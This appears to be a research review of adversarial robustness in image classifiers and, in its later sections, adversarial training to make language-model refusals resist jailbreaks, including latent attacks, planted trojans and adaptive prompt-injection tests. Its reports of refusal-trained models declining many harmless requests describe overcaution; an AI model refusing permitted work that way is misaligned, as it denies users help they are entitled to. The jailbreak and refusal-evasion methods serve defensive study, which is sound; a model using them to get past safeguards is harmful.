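Salvatore and colleagues point out that any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where the known ones fail.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, brings measured robust accuracy closer to its true value by running four attacks on each image. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically and use different losses. A third searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary, and the fourth uses only the network's outputs, so gradient masking doesn't stop it. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. In a small demonstration on the software page of RobustBench, a public project that tests and ranks defences, a network had 58% accuracy under PGD and 54% under just one of AutoAttack's four attacks.

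The RobustBench leaderboard also records the lowest accuracy to which any known attack has reduced each model. MeanSparse, a method that adds an extra filtering step to a finished network, had 75.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack designed to get around the filter lowered this to 73.1%. A different attack lowered the robust accuracy of another entry near the top from 71.3% to 64.2%.

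Only a mathematical proof gives a lower limit on robust accuracy. One small network on the leaderboard has been proved robust on 32.2% of the test images, and AutoAttack fails on 32.6%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. But its clean accuracy is only 44.7%. For the leading networks, the leaderboard gives only the upper limit.

### The record on CIFAR-10

The top network in the leaderboard's April 2026 ranking comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure that is not in the ranking; the team measured it themselves with AutoAttack. The table shows the main steps at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The two numbers after "WideResNet" give the network's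 depth and width.

| Year | Network | Images beyond the CIFAR-10 training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10, Mądry and colleagues | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | None | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Additional photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
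| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2025 | ViT-L/2 (a vision transformer), Wu and colleagues | Generated | 95.8% | 75.0% |

The share of test images that a network gets wrong under attack has fallen from 56% to about 25%, but progress has slowed. Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points between 2017 and 2020 and by about 9 points in the following five years.

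The best leaderboard entry that used neither additional photographs nor generated images has a robust accuracy of 58.1%. Better training methods and larger networks therefore account for about 14 of the 30 points gained between the first network and the 2024 one. The other 16 points came with the extra images, but the networks that used them were often also larger and trained for longer.

Wu and colleagues varied the training images but kept the network and the length of training fixed. Their smaller transformer reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD when trained only on real CIFAR-10 images. It reached 94.4% and 73.8% when 90% of the images came from a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. Transformers overfit small datasets easily, so the gain would probably be smaller for other networks. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 adds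 no new photographs, but it produces plausible images between the existing ones, where adversarial training on a fixed set leaves the boundary unconstrained. The extra variety also reduces robust overfitting.

Larger size and longer training also helped. After 2,000 passes, the larger transformer had 72.2% robust accuracy, compared with 71.3% for the smaller one. Training the larger transformer for 10,000 passes raised its robust accuracy to 75.0%.

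Accuracy is much lower on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of images of the same small size. The best entry on RobustBench has 75.2% clean accuracy and 42.7% robust accuracy at the same perturbation budget.

### The record on ImageNet

The usual ImageNet budget is 4/255, half as large. According to *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit for robust training, the standard procedure measures clean accuracy on 50,000 images and robust accuracy on 5,000. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives results for 21 networks on the same 1,000 images. The table lists some of these results.

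| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | WideResNet-50-2 | 70.5% | 40.0% |
| 2022 | XCiT-L12 (transformer) | 75.8% | 49.6% |
| 2023 | ConvNeXt-L with a modified first stage | 78.1% | 60.5% |
| 2023 | Swin-L (transformer) | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| 2024 | Another Swin-L | 79.0% | 61.4% |

With 1,000 images, each robust accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the order of the last three is uncertain. The sample also omits some leading systems, including ensembles. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that combining a Swin transformer with a large convolutional network improved both clean and robust accuracy.

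Larger networks explain only part of these gains. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) claimed a record 38.6% robust accuracy for a Swin-B after only ten passes through the data. On the common sample, that network scored 38.8%, while a 2024 network with the same architecture and number of weights scored 57.7%. The 19-point difference must have come from differences in training. *RobustBlack* attributes the success of the Swin-L in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) to its size as well as heavy data augmentation (random changes to the training images), pretraining, regularisation and averaging the weights over training.

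### Why robustness needs more data

In 2018 Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. In their problem, each of n input values averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation σ. Which class averages +1 is fixed for each input value but can differ from one value to another. A simple way to learn the weights is to reverse the signs of the examples from the class labelled −1, then average all m training examples.

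When m is small, each weight is mostly noise. On a new input, the errors in the weights largely cancel out, so the classifier can still be accurate. But the effects of an L∞ attacker's shifts add up even where the weights are pure noise. A noisy weight has an average size of about 0.8σ/√m, so the attacker lowers the score by about

$$\frac{0.8\,\varepsilon\,\sigma\,n}{\sqrt m},$$

while the score itself averages n. The classifier withstands the attack only if m is larger than about 0.64ε²σ². Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow as the fourth root of n, which is about as much noise as learning from a single example can tolerate. The number of examples needed for robustness then grows as ε²√n. They also proved that no learning method can do much better, since every method needs at least about ε²√n/log n examples, up to a constant factor.

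For example, with n = 3,072, σ = 3.7 and ε = 0.5, a classifier trained on one example is right on 99.99% of clean inputs but only about 2% of attacked ones. With ten training examples, it is right on more than 99.9% of attacked inputs. More data can fix this failure, which is the optimists' main point. However, the need for extra data depends on the problem. Schmidt and colleagues also described data in which each coordinate of an input has only two possible values, and rounding each value before classification removes the need for extra data.

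Larger datasets help much less when training includes no attacks. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks included coloured masks, noise and changes of style. By their fitted formula, the average success rate of these attacks falls by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in data, from 36% at the smallest dataset to 23% at the largest. A tenfold increase in the number of weights goes with a fall of 13.4 points. The networks with more data also tended to be larger, so even the 3.2 points may overstate the effect of data. The attacks neither limit the size of the change nor search for the worst one, so the results are not comparable with robust accuracy on RobustBench.

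### Where the scaling curve ends

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far scaling adversarial training could go on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on generated datasets of 5 million to 100 million images. They also varied the quality of the images, using a standard score (FID) that is lower when the statistics of the generated images are closer to those of real ones. For perfect images, their formula for the loss is

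$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E ,$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The constant E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. With poorer images, E is larger, so quantity can't fully make up for quality.

The formula implied that earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their datasets, and that network size and dataset size should grow at roughly the same rate. With the same computing budget as the previous WideResNet record, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with less than a third as many weights on more images, and raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%. Their largest network reached 73.7% with more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

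When the curve is converted into accuracy, it levels off near 90%. They estimated that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations. This is up to a billion times as much computation as their largest run used, and would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. Each tenfold increase in computation would add, on average, fewer than two percentage points of accuracy.

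The forecast is a long extrapolation, because no run came near the predicted ceiling. All the runs used WideResNets and the TRADES loss at one setting, so the ceiling could partly reflect this training method rather than the problem itself. Wu and colleagues beat the 2024 score by 1.3 points with a different architecture and TRADES setting. This shows that the 2024 score was not the limit, but the gain is too small to cast doubt on the curve. Better algorithms could also reduce the compute needed, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for them because they consider scaling alone impractical.

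### Why 100% is the wrong target

The test counts a network as wrong whenever its answer differs from the original label, on the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this assumption on the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best network. Three team members classified each image, first the attacked version and then the original. GPT-4 also classified the attacked images.

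If people classified the other 7,371 attacked test images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5%, which implies they were right on about 64% of the 2,629 difficult ones. Their accuracy on the original versions of the difficult images was about 25% higher, so they also misclassified something like 11% to 15% of the unaltered pictures. Those pictures alone would account for 3 to 4 of the 9.5 points that people lose, so the attack is not the only reason for the errors.

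Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed their original class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. For example, a picture of a horse might now look like another animal. The benchmark would still count "horse" as correct, so a network could get a perfect score only by making a different kind of error, which is to ignore changes that a person can see.

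With the invalid images removed, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5%, and the estimated human figure is 96.5%. This 17-point gap is a better measure of the missing robustness than the distance to 100%. Both accuracy figures are rough because they depend on the judgement of three researchers and on images made to fool one network. Attacks on a different network would produce different images, and possibly a different number of invalid ones. The close match between the human score and the predicted ceiling may also be partly a coincidence.

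### Whether more robust networks see more as people do

Reznik and colleagues compared robust ImageNet networks with people on images far outside the training budget. For each pair among four networks, they searched an image generator's inputs for pictures that one network confidently assigned to one class and the other to a different class. They collected 1,008 such pictures, and 60 people chose between the two labels.

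Each of the four networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to test it. The design guarantees an average of 50%, because a person who agrees with one network of a pair must disagree with the other. But none of the four did clearly better than the rest, even on pictures that all the participants classified the same way. By contrast, the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time.

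A fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. Their answers matched those of individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% between participants. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not match human judgements more closely, although 17 networks could be too few to detect a weak relationship.

These results are compatible with the gains on RobustBench, because adversarial training only constrains a network's outputs near natural images. But they suggest that closing the gap on that leaderboard would not by itself produce human-like vision. The perceptual manifolds of even the most robust networks still have many more dimensions than natural image classes do.

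### Whether robustness costs clean accuracy

The pessimists' main evidence is that adversarial training makes networks less accurate on ordinary images. In 2018 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which this loss is unavoidable. One strong input is either +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Another 900 weak inputs average +0.1 or −0.1, according to the label, with noise of standard deviation 1. Each weak input alone predicts the label barely better than chance, but their sum averages +90 or −90 with a standard deviation of 30, so its sign gives the right label 99.87% of the time.

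An attacker who can shift every value by 0.2 moves the average of the weak inputs from +0.1 to −0.1. A classifier that relies on them is then right only 0.13% of the time. The strong input barely changes, so a classifier that uses it alone has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

No classifier can combine the two advantages. To exceed 95% on clean data, it has to follow the weak inputs in at least some cases where they contradict the strong one. On clean data such contradictions are rare, but the attacker can create one for almost every input. If the strong input is right with probability p and the clean error is δ, robust accuracy is at most

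$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy. More data doesn't help, since the limit applies even to someone who knows the distributions exactly. To be robust, a classifier has to abandon features that predict the label, as in the account Ilyas and colleagues later developed.

Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that real image classes do not overlap in this way. In CIFAR-10, even the two closest training images from different classes differ by about 54/255 in at least one pixel value. If classes are more than twice the budget apart (16/255 here), a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is both accurate and robust, because a change within the budget can't bring an image closer to another class than to its own. They concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent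 in such data.

Their argument shows that a suitable classifier exists, but not that anyone can learn it from 50,000 images. The distances between sampled images also give little evidence about the images in between. Bartoldson and colleagues found deceptive images that lie within the 8/255 perturbation budget of an original but look like another class, so the categories people use are sometimes closer together than the budget. By their count, this affects about 3% of the CIFAR-10 test set. For those images, a classifier cannot both agree with people about the altered image and keep the original label.

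For most of the other images, results since 2020 support Yang and colleagues. Mądry and colleagues' network had 87.1% clean accuracy, while an ordinary WideResNet on the leaderboard has 94.8%. Wu and colleagues' network exceeds both, at 95.8%, and is far more robust. When they increased the weight that TRADES gives to robustness from 3 to 6, clean and robust accuracy both fell slightly, so there was no trade-off between them at those settings. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also report gains in both clean and robust accuracy in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*. Their method estimates whether each picture's background helps or misleads the network, and corrects the training target accordingly.

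Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy somewhat. The best ordinary classifiers are almost perfect on CIFAR-10, and an ordinary transformer trained on the same generated images would probably do better on clean pictures than the robust one does. On ImageNet, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) put the loss of clean accuracy at about 10%. Its ordinary transformers had clean accuracies of 80% to 83%, and no network in the 2026 comparison by Reznik and colleagues quite reaches 80%.

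### What the trend supports

On CIFAR-10 at the standard budget, networks now withstand the best known attacks on nearly four fifths of the images that still show their original class, so "largely unresolved" is too pessimistic there. It still fairly describes CIFAR-100 and the wider problem of attacks in other norms. ImageNet is in between, with just over 60% at half the budget.

The evidence suggests that more data and computation will keep raising robust accuracy and reducing the loss of clean accuracy, but not that scaling will remove the remaining vulnerability at an affordable cost. The gains have become smaller as computation has grown, and the best available forecast puts human-level performance far beyond the reach of current methods.

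Larger training runs could prove that forecast wrong. The case for scale would be much stronger if researchers kept the method fixed, increased the computation a hundredfold or more, and found robust accuracy rising well above the predicted curve. To show that scale is enough, they would need a network trained this way to classify about 96% of valid attacked images correctly and match an ordinary network of the same kind on clean ones. It would also have to maintain that robust accuracy under attacks that other researchers had designed specifically against it.

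## The same penalty in language models

A word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel value can, only replaced by another word, so researchers can't take a small step along a gradient. They instead perturb the numbers that a language model computes from the text. They first used the resulting penalty to improve clean accuracy, and more recently to make models refuse harmful requests more reliably.

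### From pixels to embeddings

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up each token's embedding, which is a list of numbers. The model's layers turn the embeddings into further lists of numbers, called activations, and the last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. Everything after the lookup has a gradient, so the formula for images also works with embeddings in place of pixels.

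Each training step computes the embeddings e of a training text. The attack and the weight update then work as they do for images, with a change δᵢ to each token's embedding in place of a change to the pixels. If the budget limits the L2 length of each token's change separately, the first-order argument for images gives

$$\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}L(e+\delta)\;\approx\;L(e)+\varepsilon\sum_i\lVert\nabla_{e_i}L(e)\rVert_2 .$$

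If the budget instead limits the length of the whole change, the penalty is ε times the length of the whole gradient. When n tokens matter equally, the first penalty is √n times as large as the second, so the same ε can give penalties of different sizes in different studies.

Other parts of the formula for images do not carry over to language models. Pixel values have a fixed range but embeddings do not, so a model could make any fixed perturbation budget negligible by learning embeddings with larger norms. An altered embedding usually matches no word, so nobody can inspect it to check that the meaning is unchanged. A text also has many acceptable continuations, whereas an image has one correct label, so the loss has to be defined on particular continuations.

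The budget is also small compared with the distance an embedding moves when one word replaces another. Two perpendicular embeddings of average length are about 1.4 average lengths apart, 14 times a budget of 0.1 average lengths. Related words may be closer together, but training within such a budget doesn't guarantee robustness to an attacker who replaces or adds words.

### Regularising text classifiers

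Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, used the penalty only as a regulariser, not as a defence, since someone who supplies text presumably cannot alter embeddings directly. Their classifier was an LSTM, a network that processes text one word at a time. They rescaled the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance so that training could not weaken the penalty by enlarging them.

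When the network had to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, adversarial training cut its test error from 7.39% to 6.21%. Replacing the attack with random noise gave 7.20%. A variant, virtual adversarial training, penalises the difference between the network's outputs for the original and altered texts, much as TRADES later did for images. It needs no labels, so it could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews, and it reached 5.91%. Random noise with the same unlabelled reviews gave 6.78%.

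The variant had a higher error rate than ordinary training on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of review snippets (19.1% against 17.9%). Miyato and colleagues suspected that the penalty on millions of unlabelled texts had outweighed the loss on fewer than 10,000 labelled ones.

Adversarial training also changed the word embeddings. After ordinary training on IMDB, "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good", because the two fit into the same sentences, but after adversarial training it was the nineteenth. Miyato and colleagues remarked that the method pushes the decision boundary away from the training examples, but they measured error rates, not distances to the boundary.

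*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to BERT and RoBERTa, two larger models already trained on a lot of text. The method updates the weights using the gradients from every step of the attack. It raised BERT's score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, from 78.3 to 79.4, and RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8.

They also measured how much an attack on the embeddings could raise the loss around correctly classified examples. The median increase fell on all three tasks, but accuracy did not always improve. On a paraphrase task, the increase fell from 0.0102 to 0.0036, but the score also fell, from 91.67 to 91.17. On a grammar task, standard PGD training made the model about 20 times more sensitive than ordinary training did, yet it scored slightly higher. Lower sensitivity therefore can't be the whole reason these methods help on clean text.

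These gains look surprising because adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on photographs. The small perturbation budgets may explain some of the difference. Miyato and colleagues got good results with a budget of 5, about 2% of the combined length of a typical review's embeddings. But Goodfellow and colleagues had also seen clean error fall on handwritten digits with a large budget, so the difficulty of the task probably matters too.

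### Making refusals hold under attack

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway. Training on such prompts takes a lot of computation because finding each one requires a long search. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) replaced the search with ten gradient steps on the embeddings.

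For each harmful request, the attack looks for the change δ that makes a particular harmful answer ŷ most probable. Training then makes a refusal y more probable and ŷ less probable under that change. Their main method, CAT, also trains on ordinary conversations, with an ordinary prompt x′ and answer y′. Leaving out the weights on the terms, its loss is

$$-\log p(y\mid e+\delta)+\log p(\hat y\mid e+\delta)-\log p(y'\mid x').$$

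A second method, CAPO, drops the ordinary conversations. It compares the trained model's probabilities with the original model's to keep the trained model from drifting too far. The table gives success rates for three automated attacks. MT-Bench rates conversation quality out of 10.

| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% | 8.14 |
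| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B, original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% | 5.76 |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% | 4.64 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% | 4.58 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% | 6.74 |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% | 5.81 |

The protection is large but uneven. PAIR still succeeded on most requests to the adversarially trained Mistral model, and CAT did not reduce PAIR's success on Phi-3-mini. Every model lost some conversational quality. The attack success rates come from only 40 harmful requests, so a measured 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

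The perturbations account for the gain. When Xhonneux and colleagues gave Gemma CAPO training without perturbations, GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points, compared with 62.5 points when they trained with perturbations from a single-step attack. The single-step version showed no sign of catastrophic overfitting, but they tested it against only one text attack, which might not expose gradient masking in the embeddings.

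The most visible penalty was that the models refused harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 such requests in the same grammatical style as the harmful ones, mostly commands beginning with words such as "Tell me". Phi-3-mini refused about a third of them after CAT. A model trained with R2D2, an earlier method that uses text attacks, refused more than half. Both methods had partly taught the models to refuse a style of sentence. The objective allows this because the attack starts only from harmful requests, whereas in image training it starts from every class. The attack pushes the boundary away from the harmful requests, and only the ordinary conversations, or in CAPO the comparison with the original model, keep it from moving over the harmless ones.

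It is less clear why protection against tiny changes to embeddings should carry over to new text. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between models' resistance to embedding attacks and to text attacks, but the p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models. The right budget also has to be found by trial and error. They used budgets from 0.05 to 0.3 times the average embedding length, depending on the model and method. When they varied the budget and one other setting for Gemma, the results ranged from a robust but useless model to one less robust than the original.

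### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training applies the change deeper in the model. If f is the part of the model up to a chosen layer and g is the rest, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, argue that deeper layers represent text more abstractly, so a small change to the activations in those layers can trigger a failure even if nobody has found a prompt that causes it. However, some altered activations correspond to no text, and in those cases the model trains against failures that cannot occur.

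Casper and colleagues perturbed the fourth of 32 layers of Llama-2-7B-chat and trained the model to keep producing desirable text. On one of two datasets, this latent training balanced keeping desirable text and forgetting harmful text better than embedding-space training did. On the other, the two kinds of text were too similar to tell the methods apart. They had also planted eight trojans, keywords that make the model produce nonsense. Latent training removed these better on one dataset and worse on the other, although the trojans were the same, and some settings entrenched them further. They did not test jailbreaks, and they conceded that nobody has a principled way to choose the size of the perturbation.

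Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested jailbreaks in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Their attack aimed for a specific harmful answer and perturbed the activations at four layers at once, each with its own L2 budget, but only at the positions of the user's prompt. As in CAT, training made a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. They also perturbed the embeddings. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B on six tests, one of which gives the model the harmful request directly. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

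| Training | Average attack success | Highest attack success | MMLU | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.6% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 100% |
| Refusal training only | 6.0% | 14.3% | 63.9% | 100% |
| Refusal training with perturbed embeddings and activations | 1.8% | 6.8% | 61.3% | 99.8% |

Refusal training without any perturbation accounted for about three quarters of the fall in average success. Adding the perturbations removed about 70% of the remaining success but lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. For Gemma, by contrast, training without perturbations did almost nothing, but the two studies used different models, data and losses.

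Llama-2 originally answered 97.6% of harmless requests. It answered 94.4% after training with perturbed embeddings, and 96.2% when Sheshadri and colleagues also perturbed the activations. The difference between the last two figures is within the variation between training runs. Perturbing both took about nine times as much computation as refusal training alone, while R2D2 took more than 6,000 times as much. Sheshadri and colleagues could still find jailbreaks by hand.

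### A test on ordinary text prediction

Next-token prediction is a cleaner test than refusals, which are awkward to measure because a person or another model has to judge each answer. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (September 2026) continued training GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million weights, on a billion tokens of web text. One copy trained on the ordinary loss alone, and six others trained on a mixture of that loss and the loss under a ten-step attack on the embeddings.

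The table shows four of the seven. In the name task, the model must predict which of two people a sentence should mention next. In the date task, it must predict a year later than the one given, and its score is the probability it assigns to later years minus the probability it assigns to the rest.

| Budget, as a share of average embedding length | Weight on the attacked loss | Loss increase under attack, nats | Gap between ten-step and single-step attack, nats | Name task accuracy | Date task score |
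|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0 | 1.642 | 0.907 | 99.6% | 0.671 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.655 | 0.153 | 99.4% | 0.609 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.494 | 0.087 | 99.5% | 0.559 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.362 | 0.041 | 99.4% | 0.442 |

An increase in loss of 1.642 nats divides the probability of the correct next token by about 5.2 on average, and an increase of 0.362 nats divides it by about 1.4. The fourth column shows that the loss straightens, as it does in image networks. A single step achieved about 45% of the ten-step attack's effect on the ordinary model and about 89% on the most robust one.

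Most of the reduction came with the mildest adversarial training, which removed 60% of the loss increase and lowered the date score by 9%. The strongest removed 78% but lowered the date score by 34%. The name task may hide a similar weakening, because its accuracy measures only whether the right name scores higher than the wrong one, not by how much.

Elimadi also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features, and found 1,196 features active on the name task in the most robust model and 1,612 in the ordinary one. This fits the account that adversarial training makes a network rely on fewer features, though the count doesn't show that the missing ones were brittle. The robustness figures all come from attacks on embeddings, the kind used in training, so they are little evidence of protection against attacks made through text.

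### What later evaluations add

Independent checks of these defences are scarce. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), the clearest of them, found that latent adversarial training concentrates the difference between harmful and harmless requests in two main components of the activations. The trained model was then more vulnerable to interference derived from its own activations. Similarly, FGSM training left a logistic regression more vulnerable to changes in a few pixels.

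*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google, gives a reason to distrust early results. It tested eight other defences against three attacks, with and without adapting each attack to the defence. The adapted attack did at least as well as the original in 16 of the 24 cases and worse in the other eight, so a fair test needs both versions. Xhonneux and colleagues had reported that the success rate of one attack designed to be adaptive fell from 100% to 0% on Phi-3-mini, but they ran it with its published commands, without redesigning it for their defence.

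*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) develops a theory of adversarial training in embedding space and still gives the computation needed to search for text attacks as the reason to use it. The experiments on refusals described here used models with at most 8 billion weights, and Xhonneux and colleagues left models with 70 billion or more to future work.

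### The boundary between refusing and complying

If jailbreaks work because the boundary lies too close to harmful requests, adversarial training should increase the distance from those requests to the nearest point where the model complies. One could define the boundary as the set of activations at which the model refuses with a probability of one half. None of these studies measured that distance before and after adversarial training, so there is little evidence for or against this explanation.

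Xhonneux and colleagues came closest to measuring the boundary's distance from the data, working in embedding space. Their trained models resisted attacks no larger than those allowed in training better than the original models did, but attacks of unlimited size broke every model. This suggests that the boundary moved farther from some requests, though they reported losses rather than distances.

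*Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models* (2026) defines a margin in activation space as the log-odds from a linear classifier trained to predict refusal from the activations. The log-odds depend on the length of the classifier's weight vector as well as the distance to its boundary. Comparing two models by this margin would therefore be unreliable, because the margin can grow without the boundary moving. The classifier's boundary may also differ from the model's own.

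It isn't clear that a flat boundary exists. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied 70 harmful requests under conditions in which a model refused 41 and complied with 29. The best single direction in activation space ranked a refused request above an answered one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using about 30 directions raised this to 84%, though that figure is probably inflated because there were so few requests. The decision was spread over many directions in which the activations vary little. Tanay and Griffin's overfitted boundaries also tilted along directions of low variance, but these results don't show that overfitting was the cause here.

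By contrast, *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) found that its defence created a single direction that controls refusal. Adding that direction to the undefended model made it refuse jailbreaks. At moderate strength the model refused few harmless requests, but at the highest strength it refused about 21% of them. The two results are compatible if training can create a simple boundary where the original model had none.

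Researchers could test this directly by finding the smallest change to a model's activations that makes it comply with each harmful request, before and after adversarial training. They would divide the size of each change by the typical distance between the activations of different requests. They would also need to measure harmless requests the same way, because the boundary may move away from harmful requests only by moving closer to harmless ones. Even a much larger distance might not stop jailbreaks, because a few added words can change the activations by more than the largest change used in training.
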